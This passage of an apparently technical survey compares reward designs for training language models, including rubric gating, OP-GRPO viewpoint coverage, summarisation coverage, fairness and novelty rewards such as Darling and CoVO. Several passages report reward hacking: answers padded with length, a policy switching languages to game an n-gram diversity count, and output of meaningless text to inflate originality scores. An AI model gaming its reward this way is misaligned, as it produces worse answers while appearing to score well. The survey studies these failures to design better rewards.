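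Strict rules are also more sensitive to a judge's mistakes. In an equally weighted sum of ten criteria, one wrong verdict changes the reward by a tenth, but if all ten must hold, one wrong "no" reduces it to zero. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* scored 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, but it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers, which had about three criteria each. At the same accuracy and with independent errors, it would get every criterion in a 20-criterion rubric right only about 36% of the time. Using the minimum score has a similar problem, because the lowest of many noisy scores is often just the one with the largest error.

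A softer rule may keep most of the benefit. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, discount a criterion when its prerequisite looks doubtful instead of cancelling it. If criterion $i$ has a judged probability $p_i$ and one prerequisite with probability $p_j$, its adjusted credit is

$$\hat q_i=p_i\big(p_j+(1-p_j)\lambda\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for weak prerequisites and 0.2 for strong ones. With $\lambda=0$ and yes-or-no verdicts on the prerequisite, the formula becomes a hard gate, and with $\lambda=1$ the prerequisite has no effect. If feasibility is a strong prerequisite for novelty, A's novelty credit drops from 0.95 to 0.30 and B's from 0.55 to 0.33, so B now scores higher than A on both facets.

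Across health, writing and legal benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.4 with the weighted sum, 64.0 with hard gating and 72.6 with soft gating. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 66.6, 64.1 and 73.9. Hard gating therefore did worse than no gate, even though grouped criteria had worked well in the medical experiments. One possible reason is that the judge in those experiments gave a single verdict on each group, so separate errors were less likely to accumulate. The medical experiments also tried partial credit for each group, on a four-level scale, and it did about as well as all-or-nothing credit (36.3 against 36.8 for appropriateness). The gain in those experiments therefore seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, and a developer can probably get it without all-or-nothing credit.

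## Rewarding balanced coverage of several facets

If the facets are viewpoints or parts of a subject, a program has to work out which ones an answer contains before it can compute a reward. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* does this with OP-GRPO, a method that uses GRPO to train small models on moral and social questions, such as one about stealing from a corrupt government to return the money to the people it robbed. Every question has a reference list of at least five viewpoints, and most of the reward depends on how much of that list the answer covers.

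### How OP-GRPO scores an answer

Training starts with supervised learning on 16,000 answers that Qwen3-14B wrote in a fixed layout. Each answer has a block of viewpoints, one sentence apiece, followed by a summary in ordinary prose. The GRPO stage then uses 12,000 questions. For every sampled answer, the scoring program

1. extracts the viewpoints from the block;
2. matches them with the reference viewpoints, using each viewpoint and each reference at most once;
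3. computes coverage, the share of references that found a match;
4. merges near-duplicates among the answer's own viewpoints and computes uniqueness, the share that remains;
5. adds a format score of up to 0.2 for following the layout, with a deduction for repeated lines.

With $N$ references, $K$ viewpoints in the answer and $u$ distinct viewpoints after merging, the two rates are

$$r_{\text{cov}}=\frac{\text{matched references}}{N},\qquad r_{\text{uniq}}=\frac{u}{K}$$

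The program converts both rates into stepped rewards. The coverage reward rises from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.3 and reaches its maximum at 80% coverage. The uniqueness reward is 0.3 if no viewpoint repeats another, 0.2 if more than 80% are distinct, 0.1 if more than 60% are, and 0 otherwise. An answer with five distinct viewpoints, three of which match entries in a list of five, therefore gets 1.2 for coverage, 0.3 for uniqueness and up to 0.2 for format.

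The steps are meant to keep small fluctuations in the matching from affecting training, but they also leave some real improvements unrewarded. On a list of ten, for example, three matches earn the same reward as two. The 80% cap matters more for balance, because an answer that matches four of five listed viewpoints gets the full coverage reward, whichever one it leaves out. A model could omit the same unpopular viewpoint every time without losing any coverage reward, so a developer who needs every facet in every answer should remove the cap.

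### Why each viewpoint can match only one reference

The program compares sentences with a sentence transformer, a small network that turns sentences into vectors so that those with similar meanings get similar vectors. The simplest matching method links each viewpoint to its most similar reference. This often produces wrong matches because viewpoints on the same question share many words. The table shows invented similarities for three viewpoints on the stealing question.

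| Viewpoint in the answer | Reference: theft is illegal | Reference: theft erodes trust in institutions | Reference: victims deserve redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing breaks the law | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Stealing weakens faith in government | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| The law forbids stealing even from thieves | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

All three viewpoints are closest to the reference on illegality, so counting the viewpoints with a match gives a perfect three, and counting the distinct references matched gives one. The correct count is two, because two of the viewpoints are about illegality and one is about trust.

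OP-GRPO handles this correctly by first accepting the pair with the highest similarity in the table, 0.92, and removing both sentences from further matching. It then pairs the second viewpoint with the reference on trust, which have the highest remaining similarity, 0.78. The only similarity left is 0.42, below the threshold of 0.70, so matching stops with two references covered. The program also masks words that appear often in the question, since nearly every viewpoint repeats them.

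An ablation on Qwen2.5-3B shows how much this matters. The scores below are average entailment scores, which are a separate model's estimates of how likely the answer is to support the reference viewpoints. The ablation also removes the step of fine-tuning the sentence transformer on about 15,000 examples of redundant and distinct viewpoints.

| Matching method used in training | Questions with 5 references | Questions with 10 references |
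|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned transformer, one-to-one | 54.6 | 42.3 |
| Fine-tuned transformer, no one-to-one rule | 39.4 | 29.8 |
| Original transformer, one-to-one | 42.0 | 36.0 |
| Original transformer, no one-to-one rule | 30.1 | 25.2 |

Prompting the untrained model for several perspectives scored 33.2 on questions with five references and 24.6 on questions with ten. Training with the worst matcher did slightly worse than this prompting on the five-reference questions and about the same on the ten-reference questions.

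The researchers also tested the matchers directly on pairing paraphrased viewpoints with the originals, counting a case as a success only if every pair was correct. The original transformer succeeded in 72.8% of cases without the one-to-one rule and 90.9% with it, and fine-tuning raised this to 94.4%. That 3.5-point improvement accompanied a 12.6-point gain in the trained model's score on five-reference questions. The model's own sentences are probably harder to match than tidy paraphrases, so the test may understate the differences between matchers.

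### Weighing coverage against uniqueness

The researchers, again using Qwen2.5-3B, varied the ratio of the coverage weight to the uniqueness weight. Coverage here is the entailment score, and uniqueness is the percentage score for distinct viewpoints.

| Coverage : uniqueness | Coverage, 5 references | Uniqueness, 5 references | Coverage, 10 references | Uniqueness, 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
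| 1:0 | 53.9 | 91.4 | 42.1 | 89.8 |
| 5:1 | **54.6** | 97.7 | **42.3** | 98.0 |
| 3:1 | 48.8 | 98.5 | 37.1 | 98.7 |
| 1:1 | 43.7 | **99.0** | 32.0 | **99.2** |

A small uniqueness reward removed most of the repetition without reducing coverage. Moving the coverage-to-uniqueness weighting from 5:1 to 3:1 then lowered coverage by more than 5 points and raised uniqueness by less than 1 point. One likely reason is that an answer can reach perfect uniqueness by listing very few viewpoints, so a heavy uniqueness weight encourages short lists.

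Without any uniqueness reward, answers kept getting longer after about step 20 of training, whereas with the reward their length settled. The paper calls this growth reward hacking. An extra viewpoint may happen to match another reference and can never reduce coverage, so rewarding coverage alone favours longer answers. The extra length didn't improve coverage, which was no higher at 1:0 than at 5:1.

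The uniqueness reward stopped the growth without a length penalty, but it only discourages repetition. An answer padded with distinct, irrelevant viewpoints would keep its full score. The paper also describes the trained models as concise, with Qwen2.5-3B averaging 327 tokens (word pieces) compared with 897 for a prompted 20-billion-parameter model. For the trained models, that comparison counts only the summaries, not the blocks of viewpoints.

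### Results on its own test and on an outside benchmark

The table shows OP-GRPO's results on its own test questions and on OP-Bench, a benchmark of 60 questions with real users' written opinions. OP-Bench clusters each question's users by opinion. A judge model rates from 1 to 5 how well an answer represents each user, and a cluster counts as covered if its average rating is at least 4. The score is the share of clusters covered.

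| Model | Own test, prompted | Own test, OP-GRPO | OP-Bench, prompted | OP-Bench, OP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | **47.2** | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34.0 | – | 0.421 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | – | **0.441** | – |

On OP-GRPO's own test, every trained model beat prompted GPT-5.4, including one with only 1.5 billion parameters. On OP-Bench, prompted GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.441, and the best trained model scored 0.428. The gap is less than one question out of 60, so the two are about level. Compared with prompting the same model, training with OP-GRPO improved scores by 72% to 115% on its own test but by only 8% to 27% on OP-Bench.

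I expect any change of benchmark would cause some of that drop, but the design of the home test probably adds to it. Its references come from the same dataset as the training questions and describe values, rights and duties. The prompt for the untrained models suggests historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, which are mostly different categories. A prompted model could follow these suggestions well and still miss much of the reference list, while the trained models had seen thousands of lists of values, rights and duties.

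The experimenters also changed the OP-Bench judge's instructions. In the original benchmark, the judge assesses whether a user would feel that the whole answer represents their view, which tends to favour one-sided answers. In the modified version, the judge checks whether the answer contains at least one clear viewpoint that matches the user's. This suits the purpose of OP-GRPO better, but it means the scores aren't comparable with those from the original benchmark.

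Broader coverage did not appear to make the answers worse in other ways. GPT-5.4 rated answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and gave the trained Qwen3-8B an average of 4.73 out of 5, compared with 4.37 for the same model with a prompt instead of the training. The main results don't show how much of any gain came from the supervised stage, because they include no model whose training stopped after that stage.

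### Covering a set of source documents

Summarisation is an easier setting for coverage rewards because the material to cover is in the input. Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2022), in *A Multi-Document Coverage Reward for RELAXed Multi-Document Summarization*, rewarded summaries for drawing evenly on several news articles. For each article, they measured what share of the summary's words belonged to phrases that also appeared in the article. They then divided the mean of these shares, $\mu$, by their standard deviation, $\sigma$, and compared the result with the same ratio for a human-written reference summary:

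$$e(y)=\frac{\mu(y)}{\sigma(y)},\qquad r(y)=\frac{e(y)-e(y_{\text{ref}})}{e(y)}\cdot\frac{|y|}{|y_{\text{ref}}|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the summary. Suppose three articles have shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in one summary and 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 in another. The shares average 0.4 in both, but $e$ is 4.0 for the even summary and about 1.1 for the uneven one. If the reference summary has $e=2$ and all lengths are equal, the rewards are 0.5 and −0.8.

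Multiplying all the shares by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so a summary with shares of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03 also gets 4.0, despite using hardly anything from the articles. Parnell and colleagues added the coverage reward to ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference summary, so the combined reward favours such summaries less. The formula would divide by zero if all the shares were equal. The factor $|y|/|y_{\text{ref}}|$ stops very short summaries from scoring well, but it also gives longer summaries a higher score when the reward is positive.

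A summarisation model was fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples. On the Multi-News dataset, adding the coverage reward to ROUGE-L raised METEOR, another overlap measure, from 29.98 to 30.53. The model scored 29.61 before reinforcement learning. With a simpler, noisier estimate of the update, the combined reward reached only 29.02, so in this case the training algorithm mattered at least as much as the reward. The paper reports that coverage rose evenly across the documents, but the evidence comes from an older generation of models.

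Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, compare topics instead of shared phrases. Qwen2.5-7B extracts five or ten topic phrases from each source document and five from the summary. A sentence transformer then gives the similarity $M_{ij}$ between source topic $i$ and summary topic $j$. With $n$ source topics and $k$ summary topics,

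$$\text{coverage}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j M_{ij},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_i M_{ij}$$

Coverage is high if every source topic has a close counterpart in the summary. Precision is high if every summary topic has a close counterpart in the source, so it falls when a summary includes unrelated topics. The Topic-F1 reward is the harmonic mean of the two, computed for each document and then averaged. OP-GRPO's coverage reward has no equivalent of precision, but Topic-F1 does not require one-to-one matches, so one vague summary topic can be the best match for several source topics.

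Length was a problem here too. In early trials, summaries grew to as much as five times the target length, and a separate reward for staying near the target brought them back:

$$R_{\text{len}}=\exp\left(-\frac{|L_{\text{target}}-L|}{L_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

A summary at the target length $L_{\text{target}}$ gets 1, one at twice that length gets 0.37 and one at five times gets 0.02.

The trained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is very small. On Multi-News, its coverage rose from 0.513 to 0.540 and its precision from 0.622 to 0.676, about level with the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. On Multi-XScience, where the task is writing a related-work paragraph from scientific abstracts, coverage rose from 0.490 to 0.554 and precision from 0.480 to 0.560. Training optimised coverage and precision, so some improvement was to be expected. GPT-4.1 also judged whether the trained or untrained model's summary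 better fitted the sources' topics. It chose the trained model's in 79 or 69 of 100 cases on Multi-News, depending on the order of presentation, and in 57 or 54 on Multi-XScience.

A separate set of runs compared the harmonic mean with each of its parts.

| Reward | Multi-News coverage | Multi-News precision | Multi-XScience coverage | Multi-XScience precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 0.542 | 0.681 | **0.558** | 0.567 |
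| Coverage only | **0.543** | 0.671 | 0.554 | 0.555 |
| Precision only | 0.534 | **0.682** | 0.545 | **0.578** |

Training on one part alone gave lopsided results, which the harmonic mean avoided, but the differences were only about 0.01. Both parts come from the same table of similarities, so a summary that improves one usually improves the other. The case for the harmonic mean would be stronger if the two parts conflicted more, for example with long answers and no length reward.

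### Mentioning a facet and giving it enough space

All of these rewards can be satisfied by an answer that treats the facets very unequally. Suppose a developer wants 40% of an answer to deal with novelty, 30% with feasibility and 30% with effectiveness. An answer that spends 80%, 10% and 10% on them mentions all three, so its coverage is 100%. A simple measure of how well the actual shares $p_i$ match the target shares $t_i$ is

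$$S=1-\frac12\sum_i |p_i-t_i|$$

This equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the answer covers only facets with a target of zero. In the example, it is $1-\tfrac12(0.4+0.2+0.2)=0.6$.

The share score can't replace coverage, though. An answer that divides its space equally between novelty and feasibility but omits effectiveness scores 0.7, higher than the 0.6 for the answer that covers all three facets. Multiplying the share score by coverage corrects this, giving 0.6 for the answer with three facets and about 0.47 for the one with two.

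Rewards for balanced coverage are rare. The closest one I know of is in a 2024 method by Lei and colleagues, described in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The method uses reinforcement learning with a "polarity distance" reward to bring the mix of opinions in a summary closer to the mix in the source documents. Because the target is always the sources' mix, a user can't choose a different one, such as 40%, 30% and 30%.

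Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, used this method as a baseline on Llama3.1-8B and found almost no effect. Their unfairness score fell from 5.14 to 5.07, where lower is better. However, the score measures something different from what the reward was designed to improve. It is called Equal Coverage, and for $G$ groups of documents, such as positive and negative reviews, it is

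$$EC=\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big|\,p(\text{covered}\mid g)-p(\text{covered})\,\big|$$

where $p(\text{covered})$ is the probability that a random document supports a random sentence of the summary. Equal Coverage is best when documents from every group are equally likely to support a summary sentence, whatever share of the text each group receives.

Li, Zhang and colleagues prefer this measure because matching the sources' proportions can produce bad summaries. In their example, 67% of the reviews are positive and mostly make the same two points, while the other 33% are negative and make four different points. A summary that matches these proportions has to repeat a positive point. A shorter treatment of the positive reviews would cover them just as well, especially since a model can convey the proportions with phrases like "most reviewers" or "a few". A developer who sets target shares should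 therefore decide whether they apply to the amount of text or the amount of information, since the two differ whenever one facet takes fewer words to explain.

Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi's own method, FairPO, improved Equal Coverage much more, from 5.14 to 4.53 on Llama3.1-8B and from 5.12 to 4.04 on Mistral-7B. It finds the groups that a summary represents most and least. For each group, it removes a tenth of the documents, all from that group, and generates a new summary. It then pairs the fairest of the three summaries with the least fair and trains on these pairs with a modified form of DPO. Human annotators found its summaries fairer than those of ordinary DPO in 18 of 30 pairs and less fair in 9. FairPO also gives more weight to pairs that correct an imbalance across the whole dataset, so it addresses balance on average as well as balance in each answer, which the previous section distinguished.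 It aims only for equal treatment, so it doesn't solve the problem of chosen shares either.

*MaD-RL* (2026) is the nearest work on targets that a user can choose. It trains a model with GRPO to match specified proportions of several categories, including uneven ones. It bases the reward on the distance between the actual and target distributions, and versions using KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence came closer to uneven targets than one using squared differences. But the proportions apply across separate answers, which the next section covers, so a target of 40% means that 40% of the answers fall into a category. Someone could apply the same distances within a single answer, given a classifier that labels each sentence with a facet. I expect the classifier to be the weak point, because a sentence explaining why a bold experiment is hard to run concerns both novelty and feasibility.

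Other researchers control each opinion's share of a summary without training on these shares. *REFER* (2025) prompts one model to estimate how frequent each opinion is in the sources, another to check the summary against these frequencies and a third to revise it. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) selects a small set of opinions with the right mix before the model writes anything. These approaches are easier to try than reinforcement learning, but prompting can lower quality. In Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi's experiments, an older prompting method made Gemma2-9B's summaries somewhat fairer, but a judge model preferred the original summaries on fluency, relevance and factuality by margins of 43 to 51 percentage points.

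### Who writes the reference list

A coverage reward trains the model to reproduce a list of viewpoints, so the list matters as much as the formula. An OpenAI model generated the references that *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* calls "human", and people then reviewed them. About 3,300 questions had only three or four viewpoints, so Qwen3-14B wrote the missing ones, and annotators checked and lightly edited them. The paper acknowledges that the lists may lean toward the values of majority groups. If they do, a model with perfect coverage would have the same lean, and the coverage score would not reveal it.

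Lists written by people can also be flawed. For *AnswerSumm* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021), ten professional linguists went through 4,631 discussion threads, marked the sentences that helped to answer the question, grouped them by topic and summarised each group. On 250 threads that several of them annotated, their agreement about which sentences were relevant was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were also instructed to put opposing opinions on the same topic into one group. With a list made this way, an answer could get credit for a topic after presenting only one side of it, so a list for disputed questions needs a separate entry for each side.

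Valid facets that are missing from the list are a harder problem. If a list has five viewpoints and an answer covers four of them, adding a sound but unlisted viewpoint does not change the reward under OP-GRPO, because it matches no reference and repeats nothing in the answer. If it replaces one of the four listed viewpoints, coverage falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the reward falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so GRPO would make the more original answer less probable.

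A reward with a precision term is stricter still. If we count matches, the answer with four listed viewpoints has a coverage of 0.8, a precision of 1 and a harmonic mean of 0.89. Adding the sound but unlisted viewpoint lowers precision to 0.8 and the harmonic mean to 0.80. Developers usually want this penalty in summarisation, since material without support in the sources is often an error. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) likewise treats coverage and the exclusion of unsupported content as two key qualities of a summary. But for an open question, no set of documents contains every reasonable answer, and the same penalty would teach the model to give only the listed viewpoints.

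A developer could reduce the damage by having a judge assess viewpoints that are not on the training lists and rewarding the sound ones, although the reward would then depend partly on what the judge considers reasonable. It would take less work to check for the damage by deliberately leaving some valid viewpoints off the lists and seeing whether the model mentions them less often after training.

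## Rewarding novelty and variety

A novelty reward needs something to compare the answer with, and the choice of comparison changes what training produces. It does not need a list of facets, as a coverage reward does. Novelty describes a single answer, whereas diversity, or variety, describes a set of answers. Ten stock jokes on ten subjects are a diverse set even though none is novel, and repeating one original joke ten times adds no diversity.

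### Novel compared with what

One way to measure novelty is to compare an answer with other answers to the same prompt. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to apply this rule. The model agreed with the human labels on 79 of the other 100 pairs. Because an answer gets credit just for differing from the others, a policy can score well by producing a different cliché each time.

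A developer can also compare answers with existing texts. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, measured the longest run of tokens that each generated poem shared with any of about 84,000 public-domain poems. This method detects text copied from the collection, but not text copied from elsewhere or familiar ideas in new words.

A third comparison uses the model's own probabilities. An answer's surprisal, $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. Measuring it takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes these probabilities anyway. But random letters have very high surprisal, and a dull idea in odd wording can have higher surprisal than an original idea in plain English.

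For some tasks, we can list the features of a familiar answer. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) ask models to describe a creature from another planet. Three judge models compare ten of the creature's features, such as symmetry and locomotion, with those of typical Earth animals. Rolling counts as a departure from the default, but walking on six legs does not. The score is the number of departures. Longer descriptions tend to score higher because they mention more features, and few subjects have defaults this easy to list.

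### How much variety trained models lack

NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts that should produce varied answers, such as requests for a riddle or a car recommendation. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt from 20 models dating from 2024 or early 2025. On average, GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma 2, for example, gave 5.66 distinct answers at 2 billion parameters and 3.03 at 27 billion.

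The benchmark also has a utility score, which counts an answer's quality $u_i$ (from 1 to 10) only if no earlier answer was equivalent to it:

$$\text{utility}=\frac{n_1u_1+p\,n_2u_2+\dots+p^{k-1}n_ku_k}{1+p+\dots+p^{k-1}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of answers, $n_i$ is 1 for a new answer and 0 for a repeat, and $p=0.8$ is the assumed chance that the user asks for another answer. Ten distinct answers of quality 8 have a utility of 8, while ten equivalent answers of the same quality have a utility of 1.8.

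Newer models have the same problem. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated over 1.1 million poems with 16 open-weight models, covering 15 forms and 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66%. The Ministral 3 models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Limited vocabulary doesn't explain the repetition, because even the model with the fewest different rhyming words used 3,794. Depending on the model, the most frequent 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 published poems. That gap probably overstates the difference, because each model wrote about 70,000 poems and the top 1% usually covers a larger share of a larger collection.

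AlienBench suggests that frontier models also have much more range than they normally use. GPT-6 Astra averaged 3.07 out of ten possible departures from the defaults when asked simply for an alien creature, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26. Their averages rose to 9.61 and 9.82 when the prompt asked for a creature as different from Earth life as possible. The 100 human participants departed from the defaults less often than the models did, so the low scores on the plain prompt don't mean that the models are less original than people. A high score doesn't imply variety either. Ministral 3 14B had the highest overall score of the ten models tested, but models in its family reuse opening lines in their poetry.

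Prompting can recover some variety without retraining. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) reports that changing only the context given to gpt-4o-mini increased the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench by 28%.

None of these surveys shows that preference training causes the lack of variety, since they don't test the same model before and after it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already post-trained, and trained it further with GRPO on a quality reward alone. Its number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench fell from 5.28 to 2.08.

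Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, explain why this can happen. If several answers share the highest reward, a policy that always gives one of them gets the same reward as a policy that varies among them, so reward alone doesn't encourage variety. Adding a KL penalty helps because the optimal policy then keeps equally rewarded answers at their starting relative odds. But when $\beta$ is low, that policy also magnifies small differences in reward. At $\beta=0.01$, a reward advantage of 0.05 multiplies an answer's relative odds by about 150, even if the advantage is only noise in the reward model.

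### How Darling rewards answers that differ

Li and colleagues' method, Darling, adds a measure of variety to GRPO. For each prompt, training follows these steps:

1. The policy produces eight answers, and a reward model scores the quality of each.
2. A classifier sorts the answers into groups that say the same thing.
3. Each answer gets a diversity score, the share of the other answers that differ from it.
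4. The program multiplies quality by diversity to get the reward.
5. It subtracts the group's average reward to get the advantage, and the policy update proceeds as usual.

With $n$ answers, and $d(y_i,y_j)$ equal to 1 if two answers differ and 0 if they are equivalent, the reward is

$$r_{\text{Darling}}(x,y_i)=r(x,y_i)\times\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d(y_i,y_j)$$

The classifier was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's, but it can process much longer answers. The table applies the formula to four jokes about programming, with invented quality scores. The first two jokes make the same pun on "bug".

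| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Reward | Advantage, quality only | Advantage, Darling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug pun | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.53 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Same bug pun, reworded | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.53 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Different joke, slightly weaker | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.70 | +0.05 | **+0.18** |
| Different joke, makes no sense | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | −0.35 | −0.22 |

An update based on quality alone favours the pun. Darling instead favours the third joke, but still makes the fourth less probable, even though the fourth is unlike anything else in the group.

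Unlike standard GRPO, Darling does not divide the advantage by the standard deviation. When a reward model gives all the answers nearly equal scores, that division turns tiny, noisy differences into large advantages. Restoring the division in Darling cut the number of distinct answers from 5.49 to 3.35. Removing it from quality-only training raised the number only from 2.08 to 2.28, so Darling's variety depends on both rewarding variety and dropping the division.

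Li and colleagues trained on 10,000 real user prompts. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model picks the tested model's answer over a reference answer, adjusted for length. EQ-Bench rates creative writing on an Elo-style scale, like the one used for chess players.

| Training | AlpacaEval (%) | EQ-Bench | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
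| None | 31.9 | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7 | 659 | 2.08 |
| GRPO, higher reward for improbable answers | 45.6 | 724 | 3.53 |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 43.5 | 639 | 4.34 |
| Darling | **55.2** | **905** | **5.49** |

The distinct count is close to what Darling optimises. Darling's 5.49 is barely above the untrained model's 5.28, so at this size it mainly prevented the usual loss of variety. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, it raised the count from 2.95 to 4.26, while quality-only training lowered it to 2.31. The writing results are stronger evidence, because the models that judged them had no part in the training. On ArenaHard's hard prompts, Darling had no clear advantage. It scored 31.1 against 33.9 for quality-only GRPO, a gap within the margins of error.

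In mathematics, quality is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so wrong solutions earn nothing and the diversity score affects only correct ones. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on another language model's judgements of whether two solutions were equivalent. They then sampled 256 solutions per problem and estimated pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right.

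Qwen3-4B-Base trained with Darling averaged 26.9% pass@1 and 61.0% pass@128 across four competition benchmarks, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% for quality-only GRPO. At 14 billion parameters, the gains were 1.9 points in pass@1 and 10.2 points in pass@128. More variety was expected to help over 128 attempts. The gain on a single attempt is more surprising, and Li and colleagues attribute it to wider exploration during training.

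Replacing the classifier with a count of distinct four-word sequences gave similar writing quality but only 3.59 distinct answers. In mathematics, using this count led to reward hacking. The policy often switched to another language or added remarks about the problem's difficulty, and pass@1 fell to 22.5%, below quality-only GRPO.

### Why addition and multiplication differ

Suppose a nonsense answer scores 0.05 for quality and 1.0 for novelty, while a good but common answer scores 0.8 and 0.2. The nonsense gets the higher reward if the scores are added, 1.05 to 1.00, but the good answer does if they are multiplied, 0.16 to 0.05. The same increase in novelty raises both sums equally, but it raises the good answer's product 16 times as much as the nonsense answer's.

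A developer could keep the sum and lower the weight on novelty. In this example, if quality keeps a weight of 1, any novelty weight below about 0.94 puts the good answer first. But the right weight depends on how the two scores are spread, and the spread changes during training. Multiplication doesn't need a weight, but it gives an answer with a quality of 0.2 and a novelty of 0.8 a score of 0.16, the same as the good common answer. It can also favour repetition when scores are negative. If a reward model gives two bad answers −2 each, diversity scores of 0.25 and 1 turn these into −0.5 and −2, and the more repetitive answer wins.

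In Darling's own tests, the choice between adding and multiplying the two scores mattered less than the example suggests. When Li and colleagues added the scores after rescaling both to the same average and spread, the model scored 53.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 55.2% for multiplication. It gave 5.23 distinct answers, compared with 5.49, and creative-writing scores were level. One likely reason is that a competent model rarely produces the nonsense answers for which the sum goes badly wrong.

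### CoVO's score for value and originality

Franceschelli and Musolesi's score, CoVO, needs neither a reward model nor a group of answers for comparison. It takes both of its parts from a frozen copy of the starting model:

$$s(x,y)=\lambda_v\log p(x\mid y)-\lambda_o\log p(y\mid x)$$

The first part measures value by how easily the model can recover the prompt from the answer. If someone asks for a gloomy sonnet, a reader should be able to guess that request from the poem. The program adds a question such as "How would you describe this text?" after the answer and computes the probability that the model would reply with the original prompt. The second part is surprisal. The program averages both parts over tokens, so that length does not dominate, and measures each token's probability relative to that of the most probable token at that point. The experiments give both parts a weight of 1.

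CoVO doesn't offer the same protection against nonsense as Darling, even though adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, because CoVO's originality term has no upper limit. In an invented example, an ordinary poem has an average probability of 0.5 for the prompt given the answer and 0.8 for the answer given the prompt, so it scores $\ln(0.5/0.8)=-0.47$. An unusual poem with 0.5 and 0.3 scores 0.51, and gibberish with 0.01 and 0.001 scores 2.30.

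Franceschelli and Musolesi saw some failures of this kind when CoVO was the only training objective. A policy can write meaningless text to raise originality, or repeat the request so that it is easy to recover from the output. Adding a KL penalty largely prevented both.

On NoveltyBench, training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with CoVO and no KL penalty raised the number of distinct answers from 4.31 to 8.71, while utility stayed at 3.9. Utility normally rises with the number of distinct answers, so the answers that counted toward it must have become worse on average. With the KL penalty, the model gave 7.13 distinct answers and utility rose to 4.88, which is better for most purposes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved less, from 3.62 distinct answers to 4.52 without the penalty and 4.31 with it.

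In poetry, CoVO also reduced copying, although the reward never compared poems with existing texts. For Llama-3-8B, the longest run shared with a public-domain poem fell from 149 tokens to 8. The model assigns high probability to memorised passages, so penalising probability also discourages reciting them. But adherence to the line-level rules of the requested form dropped from 0.36 to 0.08. With the KL penalty, adherence was 0.30 and the longest shared run was 16 tokens.

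Training on CoVO and correctness together barely improved accuracy in mathematics, from 33.6% to 33.8% on the MATH benchmark. Computing CoVO made training take about 50% longer in that experiment.

### Choosing training pairs by rarity and quality

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss but changes how the preference pairs are chosen. Lanchantin and colleagues sample a pool of answers to each prompt and score them with a reward model. The winner is the most unusual answer with a score in the top $\rho$ percent of the score range, and the loser is the least unusual answer with a score in the bottom $\rho$ percent, where $\rho$ is a chosen threshold.

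Suppose five answers have these invented scores:

| Answer | Reward | How often the model gives similar answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | often |
| B | 0.80 | rarely |
| C | 0.55 | often |
| D | 0.30 | often |
| E | 0.20 | rarely |

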